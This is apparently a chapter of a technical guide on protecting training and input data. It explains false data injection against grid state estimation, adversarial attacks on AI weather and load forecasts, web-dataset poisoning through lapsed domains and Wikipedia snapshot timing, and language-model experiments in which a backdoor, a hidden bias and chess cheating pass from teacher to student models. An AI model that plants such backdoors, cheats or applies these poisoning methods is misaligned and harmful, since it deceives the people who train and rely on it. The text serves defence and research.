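Checks between sensors work only if the attacker cannot change all the values that the operator compares. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) made this limit precise in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Grid operators cannot measure everything, so they estimate the state of the network from the meters they have. In the simplified linear model that Liu, Ning and Reiter used,

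*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings and *x* is the list of unknown quantities. *H* is a table of numbers that describes how each reading depends on those quantities, and *e* is measurement error.

The operator finds the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best, works out what the meters should have shown (*Hx̂*) and subtracts this from what they did show. The difference is the residual:

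*r* = *z* − *Hx̂*

A large residual triggers an alarm. Now suppose an attacker picks any list of changes *c* and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, so the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This is the same as before. If the original readings did not trigger the alarm, the false ones won't either, however strict the operator makes the limit.

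In a simple example, two power lines feed a third, and the meters on the three lines read 10, 20 and their sum, 30. The unknowns are the flows in the first two lines.

| Readings | Best estimate of the two flows | What the meters should show | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20 | 10, 20, 30 | 0 |
| 15, 20, 30 | 13.3, 18.3 | 13.3, 18.3, 31.7 | 2.9 |
| 15, 20, 35 | 15, 20 | 15, 20, 35 | 0 |

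If an attacker changes only the first meter, the readings no longer add up and the operator can see that something is wrong. If the attacker also raises the third meter by 5, the readings agree. In the notation above, *c* is (5, 0) and *a* is (5, 0, 5).

In the second row, each meter is 1.7 away from its expected value, so we cannot tell from the residual which one is wrong. The first or second meter may be reading 5 too high, or the third may be reading 5 too low.

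In general, with *m* meters and *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always find a change that leaves the residual unchanged. In this example, that is two of the three meters. The operator can prevent hidden changes by fully protecting *n* meters that together determine all the unknown quantities, because the only hidden change that leaves those meters' readings unaltered is zero. Protecting any two of the three meters would be enough here. The operator could then spend its money on strong protection for a few sensors instead of weak protection for all of them.

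The attacker must know *H*, which may be secret, and real power grids are not exactly linear. A slightly wrong *H* would leave some extra residual, though possibly too little to notice. To make temperature sensors agree on a false reading, an attacker may only need to put an ice pack beside each probe. Checking that sensors agree may also fail to stop a backdoor that responds to a pattern of sensor values. Researchers have planted such a backdoor using engine data.

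### Changes hidden in normal measurement noise

Even when false readings do not agree perfectly, measurement error can hide the difference. The attack by Imgrund and colleagues on Google's GenCast relies on this. GenCast takes two successive states of the atmosphere, each a global grid of values such as temperature and wind, and predicts the state 12 hours later. It makes each prediction by starting from random noise and removing the noise over about 40 steps, then uses that prediction to make the next one.

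The researchers calculated how a tiny change to each value would affect the forecast two days later at a chosen place. They adjusted all the values slightly in the most harmful direction and repeated this 50 times. After each round, they shrank the changes to keep them within a noise limit and made them average zero. Calculating through all 40 of GenCast's steps would have taken too much computation, so they used a two-step approximation.

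Besides false hurricanes, the largest changes they allowed added 24.6 °C to temperature forecasts or 221 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The researchers also moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Their attempt to hide the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing because the forecast fell to between 5 and 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would surely question in summer. They suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

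The experiments limit the size of the added noise, and the changes can spread across the whole grid. The paper's abstract instead describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, about as much as one satellite supplies. The researchers estimated that one of about 100 satellites accounts for more than 1% of the observation error on average, and they set a stricter limit of 0.25% of the normal uncertainty in the grid values. On average, false extremes of wind and temperature needed about 0.08%, and extreme rain less than 0.05%. The results therefore apply to many tiny changes and do not show what an attacker could do with a few large ones.

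Weather services check whether observations are consistent over time and space and close to the best available estimate. Imgrund and colleagues consider those checks too coarse to detect such small changes, so they gave the defender a stronger one, a chi-square test that compares the total noise in the grid with the amount expected. They assumed that the expected amount was constant and that the defender knew it exactly, although no weather service does.

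| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM, adapted from attacks on image generators | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker, adapted from attacks on robot controllers | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| The new attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The figures are the chances of detecting each attack at the strength it needs to produce a false extreme. The test usually caught the older attacks because they needed much more noise. A rough calculation shows why it missed the new one. If the errors at the grid's 65,160 points were independent, an estimate of the variance of one quantity at one height would vary by about √(2/65,160), or 0.55%, through chance alone. Raising the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08% raises its variance by only 0.16%.

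The researchers conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. This conclusion seems broader than their evidence, because they tested only the total amount of noise. A detector trained to recognise the pattern of the changes might do better, although an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

Whether the attack is realistic depends largely on its assumptions. The first is that the attacker knows the model fully, which is reasonable for now because the developers of many leading weather models publish them. An attacker without access could learn by trial and error, but 1,000 trials against a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days. The attacker could instead build a copy of the model from its published forecasts, but Imgrund and colleagues expect that to be slow too.

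The second assumption, that the attacker can alter the finished grid, is harder to accept. Weather agencies produce the grid through data assimilation, which combines observations with a recent forecast, weighting each by its estimated certainty. An attacker who controls a satellite can change only that satellite's raw measurements, and would have to find values that still produce the desired grid after assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues reply that their noise limit is conservative, and that newer AI systems may soon learn to do assimilation too, which would let an attacker calculate useful changes to the raw observations directly.

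Timing is a further problem, which the researchers do not list among the limitations. Their method starts from the complete grid, which the agency finishes only after the satellite's data has arrived. A real attacker would therefore have to predict the grid, and errors in the prediction might spoil such finely tuned changes. Agencies also update their forecasts with new observations, so the attacker would have to keep the deception going until people acted on it. The researchers acknowledge this last point, but they think spreading the changes over a longer period could make them even harder to detect.

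The later work by Arif and colleagues concerns FourCastNet, another AI weather model. Its developers had found that random noise in the starting data barely changed the average forecast, but Arif and colleagues showed that this was little reassurance against deliberate changes. In one test, they pushed a 24-hour temperature forecast towards the conditions expected after 120 hours. They concede that a meteorologist could easily spot the problem if the changes were unlimited. They then restricted the attack to chosen variables and regions, limited extreme values and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring points. Without that penalty, the changes left a visible patch on the map.

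This makes the threat more credible for models other than GenCast. The main doubt remains, because Arif and colleagues also assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and they altered the starting grid instead of raw observations.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless their operators can fully trust the data sources. For military and space operations, they suggest using only trusted and carefully validated observations, even though forecasts may become less accurate. Another option is to run a conventional physics-based forecast only when the AI model predicts extreme weather. This could expose an invented storm, but if the AI forecast hid a real one, the conventional forecast would not run. Running both all the time would avoid this problem but require more computing. Forecasters would still have to decide which forecast to believe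 when the two disagreed, because AI models sometimes predict real storms earlier than conventional models do.

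## Accepting data from external APIs and downloaded datasets

A company that buys temperature readings through an API receives only a server's response, and can't physically secure the thermometer or inspect its firmware. A company that downloads a public dataset may be in an even weaker position, because the files can come from thousands of servers whose owners have no contract with it.

### What an encrypted connection proves

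Most APIs use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" web addresses. Suppose the food distributor buys hourly outdoor temperatures along its delivery routes from a weather service. When its software connects, the server proves its identity with a certificate and a private key, as a probe can, but the server's certificate names a domain instead of a serial number. The two computers then agree on secret session keys, which they use to encrypt each message and attach a message authentication code.

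The distributor then knows which domain sent the answer and that nobody altered it in transit. As with a signed sensor reading, the temperature itself could still be wrong.

TLS also does not guarantee that every customer receives the same data. Paid APIs usually require a key that identifies the customer, so the supplier, or an intruder in its systems, could send false temperatures to one customer and correct ones to everyone else. The distributor can test for this by requesting data for the same hours through a second account or by comparing its data with another customer's.

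OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, included "unsafe consumption of APIs" in its 2023 list of the ten main API risks. Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023) explains that companies tend to trust a well-known supplier more than an individual user, and that anyone who breaks into the supplier can exploit that trust. The usual precautions are to check a supplier's response as strictly as a stranger's entry in a web form, to refuse unencrypted connections and unexpected redirects, and to limit how large or slow a response may be. These precautions mainly protect the customer's computers and may not catch false data, because an intruder can change a 4 to a 9 and still send a well-formed response.

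### From a response to the training table

The distributor should first fix the version it uses by requesting a numbered API version, a named dataset release, or a dated language model name instead of "latest". A fixed API version usually guarantees the format of the data but not its contents, so a weather service may still revise last week's temperatures.

The distributor then stores each response exactly as it arrived, with the request, the time and a hash, before any program converts or rounds the values. If the distributor later finds that its own code misread a field, it can repeat the conversion from the stored response. It can also request last March's temperatures again and compare the two copies to find revisions that the supplier never announced.

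The schema comes next. It lists the fields a response must contain, the type of each and the values it may take. The unit needs its own field, because a temperature of 5 could be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the distributor should reject a response if the unit is missing or not the expected one. If the supplier doesn't send units, a change of unit will show up only in the values.

After that, the distributor compares the new batch with earlier ones. Anything that fails goes into quarantine, a separate store that the training program can't read, until someone releases or rejects it. Quarantining single rows keeps more data than quarantining whole batches, but if 3% of the rows in a batch contain impossible values, the other 97% deserve closer checking too.

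The distributor can compare the feed with data from a second supplier. Buying data for every hour from both suppliers may cost too much, so the distributor could check a random 5% of hours. That would find a single false hour only 5% of the time, but if 50 hours were false, the chance of checking at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Weather companies often build their products on the same few public forecasts, so agreement between two suppliers may be weak evidence that the data is correct.

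The distributor also has to decide in advance what its software will do when a feed fails or lands in quarantine.

| Response to a missing feed | When it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last accepted value | Short gaps in something that changes slowly | A heatwave begins during the gap |
| Switch to the second supplier | The two suppliers are independent | An attacker who controls the second supplier blocks the first |
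| Use a model trained without that input | The input adds only a little accuracy | The spare model is out of date |
| Make no prediction and ask a person | A wrong answer costs more than a delay | An attacker stops all work by blocking the feed |

An attacker who can interrupt a feed can trigger whichever of these fallbacks the distributor has chosen, so the fallback needs as much protection as the feed. The distributor should also mark filled-in values, or the next model will train on them as if they were measurements.

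### How automated validators work

TensorFlow Data Validation, a widely used open-source tool from Google, automates much of this checking. It computes statistics for each column of a batch, such as the share of missing values, the minimum, the maximum and a histogram. It then drafts a schema from a batch the operator trusts. A person needs to correct the draft, because a schema drafted from bad data treats the errors as normal. The tool compares every later batch with the schema and lists the anomalies. It can also raise an alarm when a column's distribution moves too far from that of an earlier batch.

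Deequ, from Amazon, works more like software testing. Engineers write rules for a table, for instance that shipment numbers never repeat or that at least 99% of rows have a temperature. Deequ works out which statistics the rules require, computes them together and reports the rules that failed. It can also suggest rules based on existing data and store each day's statistics so that a sudden jump triggers an alarm.

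The operator needs more than one kind of check. Suppose the weather service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit without notice in winter, after a week of temperatures from 1 to 9 °C with a mean of 5. The same weather now arrives as 33.8 to 48.2, with a mean of 41. The distributor's range check accepts anything from −30 to 50, so every value passes. It would have caught the switch in summer, because any temperature above 10 °C is above 50 in Fahrenheit.

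For numeric columns, TensorFlow Data Validation can measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It sorts the old and the new values into the same histogram bins. If *pᵢ* is the share of old values in bin *i*, *qᵢ* is the share of new values and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The divergence is 0 when the two histograms match and 1 when they don't overlap. The histograms for the Celsius and Fahrenheit weeks don't overlap, so their divergence is 1, and a check with any sensible limit would detect the change of units.

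Pooling weakens this check too. If only one of 20 weather stations switches units, 95% of the pooled values are unchanged and the divergence is only about 0.025. A limit of 0.1 would miss the switch in the pooled data but catch it if applied to each station separately. The check also can't distinguish a unit error from an unusually warm week.

### False values that pass both checks

An attacker can change what a model learns without changing the distribution. Suppose someone swaps Tuesday's temperatures with Friday's. The week still contains the same numbers, so the range, mean and histogram are unchanged and the divergence is 0. Yet the spoilage model now learns from Tuesday and Friday shipments matched with the wrong day's temperatures. To catch the swap, the distributor would have to compare temperature with something else, such as the power its refrigerated lorries used or a second supplier's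 figures.

Small, well-aimed changes to input data can also mislead demand forecasts, as they did AI weather models. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied models that predict short-term electricity demand, often using temperature forecasts from an outside weather API. Grid operators use these demand predictions to decide which power stations to switch on the next day. The researchers trained three kinds of neural network on Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017 and on weather forecasts for major Swiss cities. They then altered only the temperatures, by no more than 4 °F (2.2 °C), and assumed that the attacker did not know the models' parameters.

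They tried two methods. In "learn and attack", the attacker trains a substitute model on historical data, calculates which temperature changes shift its forecast most and sends those changes to the real model. In "gradient estimation", the attacker queries the real model instead. It raises one temperature by a small amount *δ*, then lowers it by the same amount, and estimates the model's sensitivity as

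[*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x* − *δ*)] / 2*δ*

where *f* is the demand forecast and *x* the temperature. The attacker repeats this for every temperature, moves each one a little in the harmful direction and starts again.

| Model | Error with true forecasts | Learn and attack | Gradient estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
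| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Chen and colleagues then fed the false forecasts into a simulated grid with seven generators. When the forecasts were too low, the operator scheduled too few generators. Over ten weeks, the operator had to cut off some customers on 27% of days with the first method and 31% with the second. Forecasts that were too high did less harm and mostly raised costs.

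The grid was simplified, and the substitute model had the advantage of training on the same data as its target. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could already change the feed. They argue that an operator would not notice the change because the temperature curves look much the same before and after. That seems plausible for a single day, since two genuine forecasts can easily differ by 2 °C. Over ten weeks, an operator who compared each forecast with the temperature measured the next day might notice that the errors were consistently in the same direction. The attack changes the inputs to a model that is already trained, so the results don't show how much the same false temperatures would damage a model that trained on them.

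### Web datasets that change after publication

To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, publishers release many large image datasets as an index of web addresses, with a caption for each, and every user downloads the images separately. The index stays fixed, but the image at an address can change, and the domain that hosts it can lapse.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of a dataset an attacker could control by buying lapsed domains. They call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user receive different content from the same address. They checked which domains in ten popular datasets were for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset. For $1,000, the share is 0.02% to 0.79% in the text of the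 paper and 0.01% to 0.61% or more in a table that includes some newer datasets. On the day the COYO-700M dataset was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and logged the requests. Their servers returned an error instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also obtained valid TLS certificates for the domains, so an encrypted connection would not have revealed the change of owner.

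An attacker may need to control less than 0.01% of a dataset. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a local copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, and trained an image model on the result. They left the captions unchanged and chose images hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, it made an image filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The researchers also checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already done this. They found no malicious case, only one speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

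The other attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, frontrunning, requires no purchase. Many language models learn from Wikipedia, and developers usually download a periodic snapshot instead of the live site. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could use past snapshots to predict when the program would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About a third of reversions took longer than an hour, so a bad edit made shortly before the predicted time could stay live long enough to be copied.

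Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. For the other languages they tested, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

The researchers warned everyone concerned. According to a later revision of the paper, six of the datasets now come with a SHA-256 hash of each image, and the most popular download tool has an option to check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the warning still came without hashes.

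The hashes stop the domain attack but also reject a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A perceptual hash, which ignores small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

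For Wikipedia, the paper suggests copying articles in random order over 24 hours, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. Holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from 50% to 90%. The distributor could apply the same idea to its own downloads. If it imports a partner's editable table at 2 a.m. every night, anyone who can edit that table can predict when a false value must be in place to be imported.

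### Files from a shared collection

Companies that train malware detectors often collect malware samples from shared services like VirusTotal. NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both include the same VirusTotal poisoning case.

The record of the VirusTotal poisoning incident contains more detail about the labels than about any model. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which reproduces the ATLAS entry, dates the incident to 2020. According to this account, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files and demand payment). Many samples had arrived within a short time, and the text inside them was equivalent. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that all the samples had the same compile time, and that somebody had used a tool called "metame"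 to generate mutated versions of one original file. Some of the mutated files would not run, but the platform still classified them as that ransomware.

A developer who trained on these files would have taught a detector that certain broken files were ransomware. Neither account measures the effect on any detector, so the case is good evidence that strangers can fill a shared collection with mislabelled files, but weaker evidence that they damaged a model. A developer could limit the problem by running each sample before accepting its label, and by counting near-identical files that arrive together as one.

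### Labels and text from another company's model

Operators also use paid language model APIs to produce training data. The distributor might send thousands of inspectors' notes to an API and have the model label each shipment as spoiled or sound, or write extra notes for rare kinds of damage. The model is a data source like any other, with the added problem that the provider may change it without notice.

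A person can read an external dataset and still miss how it will affect a model trained on it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats and then asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter trains a second model, the student, on the remaining lists and asks for its favourite animal. The student names cats more often than it did before this training.

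In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) notes that a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether traits other than a preference for animals could pass between models. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences. A student model trained on those sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. It had partly acquired the backdoor from data that contained neither names nor French. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training.

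In both tests, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or word fragments, which is more information than most API customers receive. A third test is closer to ordinary purchased data because the student trained only on finished text. The teacher was good at counting letters, and training on its 11,000 answers to unrelated questions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when training updated only some layers of each model.

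Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared only when the student was trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, and it faded if the add-on was too small or too large. It also depended on the prompt. In one set-up, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before any training. The students in *Beyond Owls* also used LoRA, so those results don't show whether the effect can occur when the whole model is trained.

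A supplier might also deliberately hide a bias in a dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes one method, in which a teacher model instructed to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, writes short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers discard any answer that matches one of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". Another model then rates each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment, and the researchers keep only those that score zero every time. A customer who ran the same filters would therefore find nothing to remove.

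The simplest precaution is to ask which base model produced the data and to train a student model from a different family. If the supplier won't say, the operator can, as well as filtering the data, compare the student's behaviour with that of a version that never trained on the purchased data. None of these experiments used one-word labels such as "spoiled" and "sound". Such labels leave much less room for a hidden signal, but a dishonest supplier could still give the wrong ones.

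### Proving to others what a server sent

If the logistics partner downloads the outdoor temperatures over TLS and forwards them to the distributor, its record of the connection doesn't prove that these are the temperatures it received. TLS has the same weakness as the shared-key codes on sensor readings. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) explain in *DECO* that the client also holds the session keys and could forge the response.

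The weather service could solve this by signing its responses, but few services do. The partner could also run the download inside a trusted execution environment that signs the result, although researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack these environments.

DECO avoids both by splitting the client's role between two parties. The partner and the distributor carry out the TLS handshake together, and each gets only a share of the key that authenticates messages. The partner receives the encrypted response and commits to it by sending the distributor a value that fixes the response without revealing it. The distributor releases its share of the key only after receiving this value. The partner could then forge a response, but it can no longer replace the one it committed to. The partner can reveal part of the response and hide the rest, but it must prove where in the response the revealed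 part came from. Otherwise it could present one city's temperature as another's. In tests over a long-distance network, the handshake took 2.85 seconds, the query took 2.52 seconds and the proofs for three example applications took 3 to 13 seconds.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, offers two versions of this idea. In the first, the two parties run the client's side jointly through multi-party computation (MPC), a way of calculating a shared result without revealing each party's secrets. In the second, the verifier acts as a proxy that forwards the encrypted traffic, and the prover later shows mathematically that the traffic fits a genuine session. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these times for a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, measured by the developers on a fast desktop computer with simulated networks:

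| Connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

MPC mode is slow largely because the prover has to upload about 30 MB before each session starts. That is tolerable for one daily download, but 10,000 separate requests would require about 300 GB of uploads.

The faster mode requires more trust. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), an attacker who hijacks the network between the verifier and the weather service could send the verifier to a fake server. The distributor can run the verifier itself, but then it must be online whenever the partner downloads. *VET Your Agent* (2025) outlines an alternative in which an outside notary takes part in the session and signs a record that anyone can check later. In both modes, a notary that colludes with the partner could sign a record of a session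 that never happened. The software is also still maturing. According to its roadmap, PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, planned a production-ready version for the second half of 2026 and had paused work on full support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol.

All these systems rely on the server being honest, but they can help to expose one that sends different customers different data. One of DECO's example applications lets a shopper prove the price a website showed them, and two customers of a weather service could likewise prove and compare the temperatures they received.

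Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, propose building such proofs into the supply of training data. In their example, a company is training a diagnostic model and Alice offers her health record. If she emailed a PDF, the company could not tell whether she had edited it, so she logs in to her hospital's website through the company's app, which proves that the record came from the hospital. She can remove her name and address before sharing the record, and the app proves that she changed nothing else. The hospital does not have to alter its website or even know about the app. Juels and Koushanfar give no measurements of the resources the whole pipeline needs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a "transparent" variant for data that needs authentication but not secrecy, which would suit weather readings.

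For outdoor temperatures, though, it is cheaper for the distributor to buy its own subscription and stop relying on the partner's copy. The proofs are more useful when only the other party can log in, as with Alice's health record.

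## Accepting records from partner organisations

Suppose a second food distributor offers 10,000 records of past shipments, with temperatures and a column that marks each shipment as spoiled or sound. The receiver can read every row, but nobody can check most rows against the goods, because the goods are gone. The receiver has to rely on the partner's promises about the data and on tests of how the data changes the model.

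### What an exchange agreement should fix

Two honest companies can use the same column name for different things. An exchange agreement settles these differences before the first file arrives.

| Term | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Field meanings | "Hours in cold store" runs from unloading to loading | The partner counts from the booking time |
| Units | Degrees Celsius, with missing values left blank | A missing value arrives as 0 and looks like a cold reading |
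| Label definition | "Spoiled" means that an inspector rejected the shipment | The partner counts customer complaints instead |
| Collection method | The partner records every shipment | The partner records only shipments that someone questioned |
| Correction notices | Within two working days, with a list of the wrong rows | The receiver trains on rows that the partner knows are wrong |
| Signing | The partner signs each file and each correction | The partner denies having sent a file |
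| Liability | The partner pays for retraining after an avoidable error | The receiver pays for the partner's mistake |

Label definitions matter most for training because the model learns to reproduce the labels. If inspectors would reject 80 of 1,000 shipments but customers complain about only 50, a partner that counts complaints reports a spoilage rate of 5% instead of 8%. The model may then learn to predict less spoilage for this partner's goods.

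Corrections also have to stay in place when a partner sends new data. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, a company that collects records of people's debts, describes failures of this kind. Equifax sometimes let suppliers' batch files overwrite information it might already have corrected. It also deleted some disputed entries without keeping any record of them, so it could not recognise them when suppliers sent them again. The distributor should keep a list of corrected rows and compare every new file with it.

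### Equifax's wrong credit scores

Equifax also sells credit scores, which lenders use to decide whether to lend to someone and at what rate. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that calculates them. According to the CFPB, some scoring models then used a fixed date instead of the current one. This distorted attributes, the figures about a person that a model uses to calculate the score. An industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* gave as examples the age of someone's oldest account and the number of credit inquiries in one month.

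The error was an accident. Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, called it "a mistake made by our technology team" (Equifax, 2022). The CFPB found that the company had put "test code" into a live system.

Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 people's scores had dropped by 25 points or more. In 2022 it had reported that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more, a figure that probably includes scores that rose. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, reported in *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) that about 12% of scores may have contained errors.

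The scores were authentic and came from a supplier under contract. A signature on each one would have been valid, and the scores would have passed a range check. If 12% of scores had each fallen by 20 points, the average would have dropped by only 2.4 points on a scale from 300 to 850, which a small lender would probably not notice.

Recalculating a few attributes would have been a better check. Equifax states that the information in the credit reports did not change, so a lender with the full reports could have worked out the age of someone's oldest account and compared it with the attribute. An exchange agreement can make this possible by requiring the supplier to send the raw fields along with any values it derives from them.

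Equifax began investigating on 22 March and finished fixing the problem on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). Fannie Mae's notice is dated 1 June, almost eight weeks after the fix. Begor said in June that Equifax had been working with its customers for five or six weeks, so some lenders may have heard about the problem in late April or May. A lender that retrained a model every month could have trained on the false scores before anyone warned it.

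Early notices also gave the wrong end date. In August 2022, Equifax stated that it had fixed the problem on 6 April, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General describes that fix as partial. By August 2026, Equifax gave the end date as 8 April (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). A lender that removed scores only up to 6 April would have kept two more days of suspect scores. A correction notice should therefore list the affected records as well as the dates.

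Fannie Mae told the lenders who received the scores that they were also responsible for the accuracy of the credit data behind each loan and had to report corrected scores. About three weeks later, it decided that the underlying errors were not material and set separate rules for these loans, according to Orrick's *Fannie and Freddie release updated guidance on credit score coding glitch* (2022). Settling those rules in advance would have made the process easier for lenders.

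In Pennsylvania, Equifax agreed to review and test any change likely to harm people's scores before using it, and to keep reimbursing lenders for the error. A federal court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026 to a $100 million settlement for about four million people, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Equifax denies wrongdoing. The final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to Kiplinger.

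### Testing a partner's records by leaving them out

A receiver can also test whether a partner's records make its model worse. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed a way to do this with provenance, the record of where each row came from. It requires a trusted hold-out set, which is data of known origin that the operator keeps out of training. The method has five steps:

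1. Group the untrusted records by source, such as the organisation, device or firmware version that produced them.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all of them except one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted hold-out set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, remove that group permanently.
5. Repeat with the next group, using only the records that remain.

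An older method called RONI (Reject on Negative Impact) tests records one at a time, but a single bad row among 10,000 hardly changes a model. Testing records in groups by source can make the harm easier to detect, because 1,000 bad rows from one partner may change the model noticeably. Grouping also saves computation, because the number of models to train depends on the number of sources instead of records. Grouping by source assumes that an attacker cannot forge the provenance records or compromise every source.

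Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that sent data to a support vector machine, a simple model that draws a boundary between two classes. In the first test, they used artificial data with two features, and the attacker flipped labels and moved points towards the other class. In the second, the model had to tell handwritten 4s from 0s, and the attacker calculated which false examples would do the most damage.

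The table gives some of the accuracy figures from the first test, in per cent. A model that guessed would score 50%.

| Records per device | Devices compromised | No filter | Improved RONI | Filter by source | Honest records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4 | 73.5 | 80.2 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.5 | 88.8 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
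| 70 | 10% | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0 | 52.2 | 72.8 | 93.0 |

The filter helped most against severe attacks. With 50 records per device and 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no filter, probably because it removes any group whose absence raises accuracy even slightly, so it can discard honest groups by chance. It also needed enough trusted data. With 1,000 training records, 200 of them poisoned, the filter started to help at about 120 trusted records and came close to perfect detection at 280.

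The same group addressed the problem of chance in a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They measured how much accuracy changed when they added or removed a group of trusted records, and repeated this 20 times. They then removed an untrusted group only if doing so improved accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With this threshold and 300 trusted records, the filter still improved the model when 70% of the data was poisoned. The earlier filter had stopped helping at 50% in a similar test.

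One standard deviation is still a loose threshold. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest partners will exceed it.

Both papers used small datasets and simulated sources. Each device sent either all poisoned records or all good ones. A partner that falsified 3% of its rows would be harder to detect, because its good rows would offset some of the damage.

### Testing without trusted data

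Baracaldo and colleagues also designed a version for operators without trusted data. The operator randomly splits each source's records into a training part and an evaluation part. To test a source, the operator trains one model with that source's training records and one without them, then compares the models on the other sources' evaluation records.

A test of whether a source's records improve a model has to exclude that source's records from the evaluation set, because a model that has learned the source's errors would score better on them. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned records from the training data moved the model's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. When the evaluation set still included the poisoner's records, the removal lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, which made the bad source look useful. When those records were excluded, accuracy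 rose from 82% to 93%.

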